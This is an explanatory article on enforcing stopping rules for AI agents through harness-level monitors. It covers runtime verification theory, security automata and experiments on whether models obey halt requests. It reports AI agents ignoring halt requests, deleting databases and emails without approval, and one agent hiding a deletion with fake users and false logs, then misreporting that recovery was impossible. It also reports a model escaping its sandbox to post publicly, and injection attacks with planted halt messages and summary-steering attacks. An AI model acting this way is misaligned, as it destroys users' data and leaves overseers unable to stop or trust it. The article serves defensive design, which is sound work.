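# Runtime verification as a hard constraint on autonomous systems: stopping rules enforced from outside

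## What a stopping rule is and who enforces it

A stopping rule consists of a condition and what happens to a system once that condition holds, both set by people before the system starts. The pressure relief valve on a boiler is an old example. It opens above a certain pressure, whatever the boiler's controller is doing. Autonomous software needs similar rules because it can act for hours without anyone approving each step, and some of its actions, such as deleting records or sending money, are hard to undo.

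Most of the systems at issue today are AI agents, in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, without a person approving each step. An operator can write a stopping rule into the model's prompt, such as "stop after 200 commands", but this prompt-level instruction works only if the model follows it. The operator can instead make the rule a hard constraint by programming it into the software around the model, which then ends the run when the condition is met, regardless of what the model outputs.

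The theory behind such checks is older than language models and comes largely from runtime verification, a branch of computer science concerned with checking programs while they run. But much of the evidence on agents comes from preprints that small teams posted in 2026.

### The agent loop and its two exits

A language model produces only text. To act, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, carries out its requests and returns the results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats an agent as a model plus a harness. The model proposes next steps, and the harness determines what the model sees and can do.

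OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. In outline:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and the history so far.
2. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request that the harness carry out some action, such as listing the files in a directory.
3. If the model returned a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the output to the history.
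4. The harness queries the model again with the longer history, and the cycle repeats.

The first way a run can end is by the model's own decision. In OpenAI's account, the loop runs until the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call. The message might report that a file now exists or ask a follow-up question. Either one ends the turn, and nothing in the cycle as described checks whether the file is there.

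The other place to enforce a stopping rule is in the harness. Ordinary code has control, and the model is idle, between the tool call and its execution and again before the next query. That code can count the calls so far, add up their price or compare the requested command with a list. If the check fails, the harness does not execute the call, or does not query the model again. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a harness that ends the loop before the turn in which the model would have decided whether to continue.

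Many agents seem to rely mainly on the model to decide when to stop. *Bounded Loops*, a preprint by Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), argues that in the dominant agent frameworks a step ends when the agent reports that it has finished. It cites a survey in which 42 of 70 open-source agent projects used some variant of the unstructured agent loop. That figure supports the claim only loosely, because it doesn't show how many of the projects also have an outside limit. Better evidence comes from a harness that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published in August 2026. According to *Bounded Loops*, the harness's documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and states that no independent evaluator decides whether the objective is complete. The harness also caps the number of rounds, but a run can end as a success only when the model declares the objective complete.

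### An invented example

The following case is invented, and it serves to make the definitions concrete. A company runs an agent overnight to clear old records from a customer database. The operator sets these rules:

- The run ends after 200 tool calls or 20 dollars of spending, whichever comes first.
- The agent may delete nothing before a verified backup exists.
- The agent may delete no more than 1,000 rows without a person's approval.
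- The task counts as done when a restore test and a record count both pass. The restore test loads the backup into an empty database, and the record count compares the rows that remain with the number expected.

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, describes a similar real case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to the paper, the agent then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion.

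### Checking one run while it happens

Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define the field as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. The check works on a trace, the recorded sequence of events in the run. In the example, a trace might read: backup started, backup verified, 400 rows deleted, 300 rows deleted. A monitor is the component that reads the trace and gives a verdict on the property. For the approval rule, it could be a few lines of code that add up the deleted rows and compare the total with 1,000.

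A monitor needs a third verdict, inconclusive, in addition to true and false. Leucker and Schallhart discuss a property with the same form as the backup rule, that nothing bad may happen before the program calls its initialisation function. For the backup rule, the verdict becomes false if the trace shows a deletion before any verified backup, and true if a verified backup comes first. Either verdict then holds for the rest of the run. Until one of these events occurs, the verdict is inconclusive. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report the rule as satisfied when the next tool call could still break it.

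Runtime verification in its strict sense only detects violations, as Leucker and Schallhart point out, so someone has to add a reaction if a violation is to stop the system. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019), in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, the report of a European working group, call the reaction passive when the monitor leaves the run more or less alone and active when it changes what the system does. A stopping rule needs an active reaction and a monitor that works during the run. Monitors can also check recordings, but then the verdict comes too late to prevent damage. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded agent behaviour against formally written policies, so that it can compare the policies on exactly the same behaviour.

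A check fails closed if it blocks the action or stops the system when the check is broken or gives no answer. For example, if the service that verifies backups times out, the harness treats the backup as unverified and blocks the deletion. A check that let the deletion through would fail open.

### How this differs from testing and from proof

Developers test software by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its behaviour with what they expected. Ahrendt and colleagues describe testing as highly effective at uncovering bugs but unable to guarantee correct behaviour under all circumstances. They also note that it typically ends with development, which leaves the running software without a safety net. Fifty rehearsals on a copy of the customer database provide evidence about how the system will behave on the fifty-first night, but a monitor checks what it actually does that night.

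Model checking, the main automatic method of proof before deployment, examines every possible execution of a model of the system. When it succeeds, the result covers runs that nobody has yet tried. Its two well-known weaknesses are that the number of states to examine tends to explode and that the result holds for the model, from which the real program may deviate. Runtime verification is a smaller problem because a monitor only has to establish whether one trace is permitted, whereas model checking has to establish that all of a system's behaviours are. When the set of permitted behaviours is written as a nondeterministic finite automaton, which is a standard choice, Leucker and Schallhart give the complexity as PSPACE-complete for all behaviours and NLOGSPACE-complete, a provably smaller class, for a single trace.

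More important for agents, a monitor needs no model of the system it watches. Leucker and Schallhart wrote in 2008 that analysing autonomous software agents before they run was "next to impossible", because the overall behaviour depends so heavily on the agents involved. The same difficulty applies to language-model agents. Nobody can list everything the model might request next, but the harness around it receives each request as it comes.

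Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, describe limited execution coverage as the tradeoff of runtime verification. If the monitor finds no violation in one run, that doesn't prove later runs will have none. The monitor also doesn't make attempted violations less likely, and it catches them only if its trace contains the event.

### Safety, liveness and the use of a limit

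The standard account of which violations a monitor can detect starts from the distinction between safety and liveness properties, which *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made precise. The paper models an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences.

A safety property, such as "no deletion before a verified backup", requires that some bad thing never happens. If an execution violates the property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterward can undo the violation.

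A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the clean-up eventually finishes." No finite stretch of execution can violate it, since the good thing may still happen later. An agent that has made 5,000 tool calls and keeps repeating the same steps has not violated the clean-up property, because it might finish on call 5,001.

A monitor sees only a finite trace, so it can detect any violation of a safety property (provided the trace records the relevant events) but can never detect a violation of a liveness property. A later theorem shows that a monitor that can only halt the system can enforce nothing beyond safety properties. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a requirement that mixes the two can be split into those parts. For example, "Make a verified backup, and delete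 nothing until then" combines a rule against deleting anything before a verified backup exists with a demand that the backup eventually be made. A monitor can detect a violation only of the rule against deleting.

The limit of 200 tool calls therefore does more than save money. A monitor cannot check "finish eventually", but it can check "finish within 200 tool calls", which is a safety property because a run still unfinished at the end of call 200 has identifiably failed. If the number is badly chosen, a run that needed 210 calls will end for no good reason. Without some number, though, the harness has no basis for stopping a run because it is too long.

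### What "cannot argue past" means

An agent cannot argue past a check if the outcome does not depend on the agent's explanations. Two runs with the same actions and the same results in the database must get the same verdict, even if in one the model writes nothing before it requests the deletion and in the other it first writes a persuasive paragraph on why the backup is unnecessary tonight.

The outcome may depend on the agent's actions, and usually it should. If the agent has a backup made and it passes verification, deletion is allowed, as the operator intended.

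Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this idea into three conditions for the check that decides whether a task is done. The check and the agent must be separate objects, the check must not take the agent's transcript as input, and the agent must be unable to write to the check's code. They argue that the common practice of keeping a validation step in the same code repository as the work meets only the first condition. The agent that wrote the work could also have changed the test, and the validator often receives the agent's own summary, so bad work can pass if the agent describes it well.

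The boundary between an explanation and an action is less clear than the definition suggests. Suppose the backup rule looks for a file named "backup_verified", and the agent can create files. Creating the file is an action, but the file contains only the agent's claim. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this defect self-attestation, because the party being judged supplies the value, even if the criterion is strict. Their remedy is to use a value the agent does not control, which in this example means that the harness runs the verification itself. DeepSeek's harness has a related gap. It accepts a declaration of completion only with human input in the current turn or from the right round of the current goal, which restricts who may declare the work finished but does not establish whether the declaration is true.

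The approval rule has a different weakness. Even if the harness ignores everything the agent writes and checks only for a person's approval, that person will probably read the agent's reasons and could be persuaded by them. The rule is therefore a hard constraint only if the agent cannot persuade the approver.

An agent that cannot argue its way past a monitor may still be able to bypass it. If the monitor checks only one of the agent's two database connections, the agent can use the other. Computer security's long-standing answer to this problem is the reference monitor, a check that every access must pass through.

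### Forbidden, out of budget, or done

A run may have to stop because the next action is forbidden, because it has reached a limit, or because the work is done. A check for one of these conditions usually doesn't detect the others.

| Question | Rules in the example | What the check reads | What follows about the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the next action forbidden? | Verified backup before deletion; approval above 1,000 rows | The requested action and the trace so far | Nothing about the rest of the task |
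| Has a limit run out? | 200 tool calls; 20 dollars | A counter and a running bill | Nothing; the agent may be nearly finished or stuck |
| Is the work done? | Restore test and record count | The backup and the database | The work meets the stated tests |

Ng and colleagues separate preventive mechanisms, which block dangerous actions, from evidential ones, which require proof that the work happened. A spending limit fits neither category very well. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a loop five possible outcomes: done, halted with its budget exhausted, paused for an approval, killed by an operator's switch, or in error because the check could not reach a verdict. They stress that only "done" is a claim about the work. None of the five is reserved for a forbidden action, which is reasonable in a paper mainly about completion but would be an odd omission in a harness that guards a database.

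Confusing the questions causes practical problems. Suppose the agent reaches call 200 with 600 of 900 old records gone. If the company's scheduler logs every run that ends without a crash as a success, the morning report will show a clean database. Or suppose the agent deletes 50 current customers by mistake, then makes its backup, and then leaves 50 old records in place to reach the expected total. The restore test passes because the backup is an accurate copy of the already damaged database, and the record count passes too. Only the backup rule, applied at the first deletion, would have caught the problem.

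A subtler mistake is to treat the 1,000-row rule as a budget because it contains a number. The agent may use all 200 of its calls without breaking a rule. But a request that goes past 1,000 rows needs a person's decision, so it is sensible to hold the request until someone has reviewed it.

Outside checks on completion seem to be the rarest of the three in deployed systems. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that verification, not the model's confidence, should determine when a loop ends. Ng and colleagues reviewed 12 public agent systems and harnesses and found that only 2 documented anything like a gate that requires evidence before the agent may submit its work. Some of the other 10 may have such a gate without documenting it.

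## Deciding which stops can be left to instructions

An operator can write a rule into a prompt in a minute, but enforcing it in the harness takes programming, testing and upkeep. It therefore makes sense to leave a stop to an instruction if the model follows it often enough. The more damage one failure would do, the more reliably the model must comply. In the experiments so far, compliance ranges from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and how the request reaches it.

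### Asking an agent to stay out, or to stop

The preprint *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* contains the most direct comparison of requested and enforced stops. Its author, Thamilvendhan Munirathinam, devised the Recuse Signal, a standard notice that a server can send to any agent that connects to it. As with robots.txt, the file in which a website lists pages it wants crawlers to leave alone, nothing happens to a program that ignores the signal. The notice can be a "deny", which is a request not to begin, or a "halt", which is a request that an agent already at work issue no further commands and report what it has done.

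To test the deny notice, Munirathinam had agents log in to a server and report how full its disk was. The task was harmless and the login details worked. When an agent connected, it received a banner describing the server as a production system closed to AI agents, with a request to disconnect and tell the operator. In a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each withdrew in all five trials. Without the banner, both completed the task every time.

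The halt test used a longer task, a read-only health check of the server. The agent had to look up disk use, memory, load and the busiest processes, then write a summary. A halt notice arrived after its first or second command, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

| Notice and where it appeared | Model | Runs in which the agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Deny, on connecting | GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 |
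| Deny, on connecting | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| Deny, on connecting | GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
| Deny, on connecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 |
| Halt, in the conversation | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Halt, in tool output | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Halt, in tool output (later repeat) | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Halt, in tool output (later repeat) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 20 |

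A fifth model in the deny test, the open-weights Llama-3.3-70B, registered the banner in only 3 of 20 trials and produced mostly garbled output in the rest. It did not withdraw in any of those 3 trials.

In the 40 halt trials with the two OpenAI models, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the halt, which was essentially the rest of the health check. None of the 20 final messages mentioned the halt when it was in tool output, but all 20 did when it was in the conversation, so those agents had registered the request and finished the job anyway. Munirathinam concedes that an agent running two more harmless commands may be wrapping up rather than disregarding the halt, and that the measure does not separate the two. The distinction would matter less if one of the remaining commands deleted something.

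A model's response to one kind of notice is a poor guide to its response to another. GPT-4o-mini obeyed every deny notice but no halt notices. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest compliance rate of the four models in the table when denied before starting work, and the highest when halted during it.

Two milder notices had no useful effect. A "throttle" notice asked agents to slow down, but they issued about as many commands as with no notice. A "warn" notice asked them to proceed but mention the warning, and in 100 trials no agent mentioned it. Agents did distinguish these notices from a deny, since none withdrew in the 176 trials where the banner registered.

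In a final experiment on a simulated task, Munirathinam added code to the harness that checked every tool result for the halt line and ended the loop when it appeared. This stopped 120 of 120 runs across six models. Without the code, the agents stopped voluntarily in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models stopped in 8 of their 100 runs.

The 120 of 120 result was guaranteed because the code ends the loop once the halt line arrives, whatever the model would have done next. It shows that the code worked but does not measure the models' behavior. Munirathinam does not claim that the result would hold against an adversarial agent, which might act outside the loop. The voluntary stopping rates are more informative, but they come from small groups of trials, short tasks and mostly older models.

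### Newer models and a way to check the request

In *ShutdownMod*, an October preprint, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent models. They cut off recordings of agents working on software tasks, inserted a stop request and asked the model for its next response. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The request had six versions, including a plain "stop now", an emergency halt from a human overseer and a warning that the run had used 95 percent of its budget. In the main experiment, the model could also have the harness check a cryptographic signature, which confirmed that the request came from the operator.

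With the signature check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of responses on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 percent of responses on each benchmark. These results are far better than the halt results for GPT-4o, but newer models may not be the only reason, because Biyani and colleagues also gave the models explicit instructions on how to answer a shutdown request, which Munirathinam's agents did not have.

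In a second experiment, the researchers removed the signature and presented the same requests as plain text. In a third, they hid the emergency-halt message in files and query results that the agent read during its task, where an attacker might put it, so the right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, plain text | Stopped for a planted request |
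|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Most models that reliably obeyed a plain request also obeyed many planted ones, and the three that most often ignored plain requests almost always ignored planted ones too. Fable 5's 23 percent may therefore reflect a caution that operators want in other circumstances. Without a signature, the model has to guess from the text who wrote it, and a better-worded instruction doesn't solve that, because an attacker can copy the wording. An operator who ends the run through the harness avoids the problem, since the command never passes through the model. (Munirathinam's code does not avoid it entirely.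 It reacts to a line in tool output, so anyone able to plant that line could end the run.)

On SWE-chat, 60.8 percent of the failures came after the harness had confirmed the signature and notified the model that the request was genuine.

These tests are probably better evidence of differences between conditions than of failure rates in real use. The researchers blocked all task commands and recorded only the model's immediate reaction. Two other models, acting as judges, rated the benchmark recordings as very likely to be evaluations even before the stop request appeared, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The SWE-chat recordings looked more like ordinary work, and four of the seven models had no failures on them.

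### Why an instruction fails without ill intent

Perez, a law professor, concludes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that engineers have made real progress on AI systems that resist being stopped but have no robust solution yet. An instruction to stop can also fail because it competes with the task, goes unnoticed, conflicts with another text or disappears from the model's context.

An instruction to stop competes with the task the operator has already given the agent. Biyani and colleagues had a separate model classify the reasons that agents gave for not stopping. Agents put the task first in 25.8 percent of the classified failures on SWE-chat, and cited nearly finished work in 14.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified. These stated reasons may not be the real causes, and agents gave no reason in about half of the failures on SWE-bench Verified. Budget warnings seem especially prone to this problem.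 As plain text, they produced the most failures on both benchmarks, 20.6 and 31.1 percent. Kimi K3 answered one such warning, which told it to stop immediately, with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

Agents have a similar problem when a user changes a task instead of ending it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew part of a request midway. Even capable agents often kept working from assumptions that the update had made obsolete.

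Munirathinam attributes the unacknowledged halt instructions in tool output to the agent reading command output for the figures it needs and treating the rest as noise. Ignoring instructions in tool output is also a reasonable defence against planted ones. An operator who relies on an instruction should therefore put it in the conversation, although for the two OpenAI models this made the halt visible but not effective.

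An agent reads web pages, documentation and project files as it works, and many of them contain instructions of their own, which can contradict the ones it was given. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July or earlier that year, in which an internal model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask participants to submit results as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's public code on GitHub.

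OpenAI had also set up a sandbox to block outside access, but the model got past it in about an hour, so not every outside barrier is enough. The case still shows how an unambiguous instruction can be overridden by a document that the operator didn't write and may not have read. Munirathinam saw models resolve this conflict both ways. When the prompt stated that the server's owner had authorised the disk check, GPT-4o ignored the deny banner in 4 of 5 trials, while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code still withdrew in both of its trials. Both responses are defensible, so it is hard for an operator to predict which one a model will choose.

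An instruction can be lost from the context during a long run. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so many harnesses replace the earlier history with a summary, a step known as compaction. The summary usually keeps the goal and the progress so far, but it may omit a rule such as "ask me before deleting anything".

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the conversation was compacted into a summary. After compaction, the user sent a neutral message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the rule. Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number to 13, so losing the text explains much of the problem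 but not all. In a broader test of several summarising methods, only 17 percent of such rules survived on average.

The experiment follows a real incident. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it rapidly delete emails from her inbox (Fortune, 2026). Compaction was the likely cause, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, because the inbox was too large for the agent's context.

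*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this kind of deletion from a gradual loss of influence while the rule is still in the text, and describes an attack that steers the summary into omitting a legitimate rule. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) documents the gradual loss. By turn 13 of a routine debugging session, the model Mistral Large 3 still included a required incident number in every response but broke a rule against bullet points in 63 percent of them. Three of the four models with comparable data showed the same difference between requirements and prohibitions. These were harmless formatting rules, and models may follow prohibitions on dangerous actions more reliably. Still, many stopping rules are prohibitions, and an operator who sees the agent following a visible requirement can't infer that it is still following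 its other rules.

In a real deployment, it may be impossible to tell which of these causes applied. The Replit agent deleted the database during the code freeze of July 2025, even though its user, Jason Lemkin, had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model can produce an explanation like that without access to the cause. It also told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible". According to Fortune (2025), his remedies included separate development and production databases, better ways to restore data and a planning-only mode for the agent. These all limit the damage without requiring the agent to remember the freeze.

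### What instructions do well

Instructions can cover situations that nobody foresaw. The operator of the database clean-up might tell the model, "Stop and ask if anything about these records looks odd." The model could apply that to customers with future bookings, a table that another department has started using, or dates in the wrong format. A monitor can check only the cases that someone has written down, and no programmer could list them all in advance.

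Stop instructions also take almost no effort to add, and some models follow them reliably. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed all 20 deny notices. An agent that stops on request can finish the current step, leave files in order and report its progress, whereas a harness that ends the loop may leave the work half done.

Operators can make instructions more reliable too. Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90 percent of users' rules by extracting them before compaction and adding them back after the summary. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and reports that training a model to retain them kept its behaviour consistent with them for longer.

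Enforcement, for its part, can make an agent worse. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents multi-step projects with rules about which steps were finished, cancelled or waiting for something else. They kept the rules constant and varied only how the agent received the current state of the project. For a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that did not reason before each turn, the share of projects completed without error was:

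- 38 percent when the agent had only the conversation so far;
- 55 percent when it also saw an accurate checklist;
- 84 percent when software told it at each turn what the checklist implied;
- 98 percent when software also refused any step that broke the rules.

When the model reasoned before each turn, the last two no longer differed significantly. On a separate airline-booking benchmark, enforcement raised the larger model's success rate from 39 to 54 percent but did not help a smaller model that rarely broke the airline's policy. On a benchmark where the software had to recognise from free text whether it was time to act, the smaller model did worse when the software's decision was enforced than when the model had only the conversation.

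Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement is worthwhile when failures are frequent and software can identify them from the recorded state. Frequency is the weaker criterion for stopping rules. The study's scoring counts every failed project equally, but an agent that deletes the wrong database once in a thousand runs may need a hard constraint more than one that often sends a badly formatted report.

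### Choosing for each rule

Whether a stop can be left to instructions depends on whether someone can undo the action, how much harm it could do, how quickly it happens, and whether code can check the stopping condition.

**Reversibility** is often overestimated. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request that its model had opened, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions. Backups can fail as well. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's production database with a single request to its cloud provider. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the backups were on the same storage volume, so they were deleted too.

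**The size of the harm** determines what failure rate is tolerable. Suppose an agent runs every night and follows an instruction on 99 percent of nights. If the nights are independent, the probability of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97 percent. That may be acceptable if a failure leaves an untidy log file, but not if it deletes customer records. Repeating the instruction in more places may not help much. PocketOS's founder said that both the coding tool's built-in rules and the company's own project rules had failed, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. The same model reads both sets of rules, so they can easily fail together.

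**Speed** matters because a person can't correct a failure that is over before they notice it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Yue was watching her agent but couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was on, according to her post in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

Enforcement is limited to rules that code can check. Code can count deleted rows, but it can't reliably decide whether a record looks odd. If code can't check an important rule, the operator can enforce a cruder rule that limits the damage, require a person's approval or withhold access altogether.

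The table applies these considerations to the database clean-up, with two instructions added to the operator's original rules. The enforced rules should also appear in the prompt so the agent can plan around them.

| Rule | Can someone undo a failure? | Possible harm | Time to react | Can code check it? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion before a verified backup | Perhaps not | Permanent loss of customer records | Seconds | Yes, from the trace | Enforce |
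| No more than 1,000 rows deleted without approval | Mostly, from the backup | Lost work and interrupted service | Seconds | Yes, by counting rows | Enforce, with a person deciding |
| End after 200 tool calls or 20 dollars | No, but the sums are small | A larger bill the longer it runs | Minutes to hours | Yes, with a counter | Enforce, because it is cheap and agents may treat a budget warning as a reason to hurry |
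| Done only when the restore test and record count pass | Yes, if someone notices in time | The company relies on a bad backup | Hours to days | Yes, for the stated tests | Enforce |
| Stop and ask if the records look odd (added) | Mostly, once a backup exists | Up to 1,000 wrong deletions before the approval rule applies | Seconds | No | Instruct, and rely on the backup and row limit if it fails |
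| Leave a short summary of the work (added) | Yes | Inconvenience | Hours | Only whether a summary exists | Instruct |

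## Writing a stop condition that a monitor can check

The operator of the database clean-up wants to enforce four rules, all written in English. Before a harness can apply a rule, someone has to decide which events matter, what the monitor must remember and which event stops the run. The rule that the agent must not delete anything until a verified backup exists is short enough to translate in full.

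### From a sentence to an automaton

The programmer first chooses the kinds of event the monitor can tell apart. This rule needs three. *Verified* means the harness has tested the backup and found it sound. *Delete* is a request to remove rows. *Other* covers everything else, including the start of a backup and any claim by the agent that the backup is fine.

The monitor itself can be a finite-state automaton, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as events arrive. Two states are enough:

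| Current state | On *other* | On *verified* | On *delete* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup yet (start) | Stay | Move to "backup exists" | No move, so stop the run |
| Backup exists | Stay | Stay | Stay, and let the deletion proceed |

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) calls such devices security automata. His first example also has two states, and it stops a program that tries to send a message after reading a file. The automaton receives each step just before the system takes it. If the current state has a transition for that step, the step goes ahead. Otherwise, the system halts.

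Here is the backup automaton on two possible nights:

| Step | Good run | State afterwards | Bad run | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the tables | No backup yet | List the tables | No backup yet |
| 2 | Start a backup | No backup yet | Start a backup | No backup yet |
| 3 | Backup verified | Backup exists | Request to delete 400 rows | No move: run stopped |
| 4 | Delete 400 rows | Backup exists | | |
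| 5 | Delete 300 rows | Backup exists | | |

The request to delete 400 rows is identical in the two runs. A check based only on the current action would have to allow both requests or block both, so the monitor also has to store some information about the run, though a single yes-or-no value is enough for this rule.

The approval rule needs a running total. A diagram with a state for every total from 0 to 1,000 would be unreadable, so Schneider also writes automata as a few variables with conditions for updating them. Some rules need memory that grows without limit, such as a rule that a value must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, but Schneider sees no sign that security policies in real systems need much storage.

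An exact translation can still fail to do what the operator wanted. Once the automaton reaches "backup exists", it never leaves that state. Suppose the harness verifies a backup at one o'clock and customers place orders until three. If the agent then starts deleting, the monitor allows it, although the backup lacks two hours of orders. The English sentence set no limit on the backup's age. The programmer could make the automaton return to "no backup yet" whenever a customer changes the data, but then the monitor would have to receive those changes as events.

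### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider also asked which rules this kind of monitor can enforce. The monitor observes the steps of one execution and can end it, but it has no information about later steps or about other executions the system might have produced. He derives three conditions, in which p(σ) can be read as "execution σ passes the monitor's test".

1. **The test applies to one execution at a time.** Some security requirements don't have this form. Whether an agent's report leaks a salary depends on whether the report would have been different with a different salary, and no single run contains that comparison.
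2. **A failed beginning cannot recover.** If a finite execution τ fails the test, then every longer execution that starts with τ fails too: not p(τ) implies not p(τσ) for every continuation σ. The system might stop at τ, so the monitor cannot let a forbidden beginning pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
3. **Every failure shows after finitely many steps.** If p(σ) is false, there is some number i such that the first i steps of σ already fail the test.

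Under these conditions, every execution that breaks the rule does so by some finite point, after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. A rule with this property is called a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the system can therefore enforce only safety properties, however fast or intelligent it is.

A liveness property such as "the clean-up eventually finishes" fails the third condition. The standard repair is to replace "eventually" with "within N steps", as the operator has already done with the limit of 200 tool calls. The monitor then stops any run that is still unfinished after 200 calls, but it cannot make the agent finish. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's payment. An automaton can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can still obey by doing nothing.

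Halting doesn't enforce every safety property either. Suppose the agent locks the customer table while it works, and a rule limits any lock to 60 seconds. This is a safety property because a violation would be detectable as soon as the time was up. But if the harness halts the agent at second 59, the lock may remain in place past the limit. Schneider makes this argument about access to a shared resource, and notes that a limit in execution steps is enforceable because a halted system takes no more steps. Under a step limit, the agent would never exceed its permitted number of steps, but customers still couldn't place orders if the halt left the table locked.

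Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. An agent's harness deals with both kinds. It can block the agent from deleting rows in a table, but if another department's nightly job deletes rows from the same table, the harness can at most record the deletion.

Several monitors of this kind can check the same run, and if any one of them can halt it, they enforce all their rules. Halting early never breaks a safety property, so a new rule can't cause a violation of an old one. The operator can therefore write and test the backup rule, the row limit and the call limit separately. Each added rule may still halt harmless runs, and Schneider points out the extreme case, a rule so strict that it forbids every execution.

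*More Enforceable Security Policies* compares monitors that can only end a program with monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. Later work on the second kind, called edit automata, proved that they can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as "every deletion is eventually logged". A halting monitor can't enforce this rule, because a run that has deleted rows without logging them might still log them later. An edit automaton could hold the deletion back until the agent submits the log entry, then carry out both, or it could write the entry itself. But holding an action back is awkward with a language-model agent, because the model usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next.

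### True, false and inconclusive

Before relying on a rule, its author should find out whether a monitor for it could ever report a violation. For this, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give exact definitions of the three verdicts, based on how the run could continue:

- True, if every possible continuation satisfies the rule.
- False, if no possible continuation satisfies it.
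- Inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

Their rules use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The backup rule becomes ¬delete U verified, or "no deletion until verified". A program can turn such a formula into a monitor by building one automaton for the rule and another for its negation. The monitor follows both as the trace grows. While both can still accept some continuation, the verdict is inconclusive. Once only one can, the verdict is final, and the monitor reports it at the earliest event that determines it. For the backup rule, the result is the automaton above with a third state for "violated".

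(Strictly, "until" in this logic also requires that verification eventually happens. The monitor is the same without that requirement, because no finite trace can violate it.)

In the worst case, the size of the monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Such growth seems rare in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a published collection of common specification patterns, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. *LTL3 Tools*, a software package based on their work, generates monitors from formulas.

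The verdicts a monitor can reach vary with the form of the rule:

| Rule | Possible verdicts | Can a monitor detect a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion before a verified backup | Inconclusive, true, false | Yes |
| Never touch the billing table | Inconclusive, false | Yes |
| Finish within 200 tool calls | Inconclusive, true, false | Yes |
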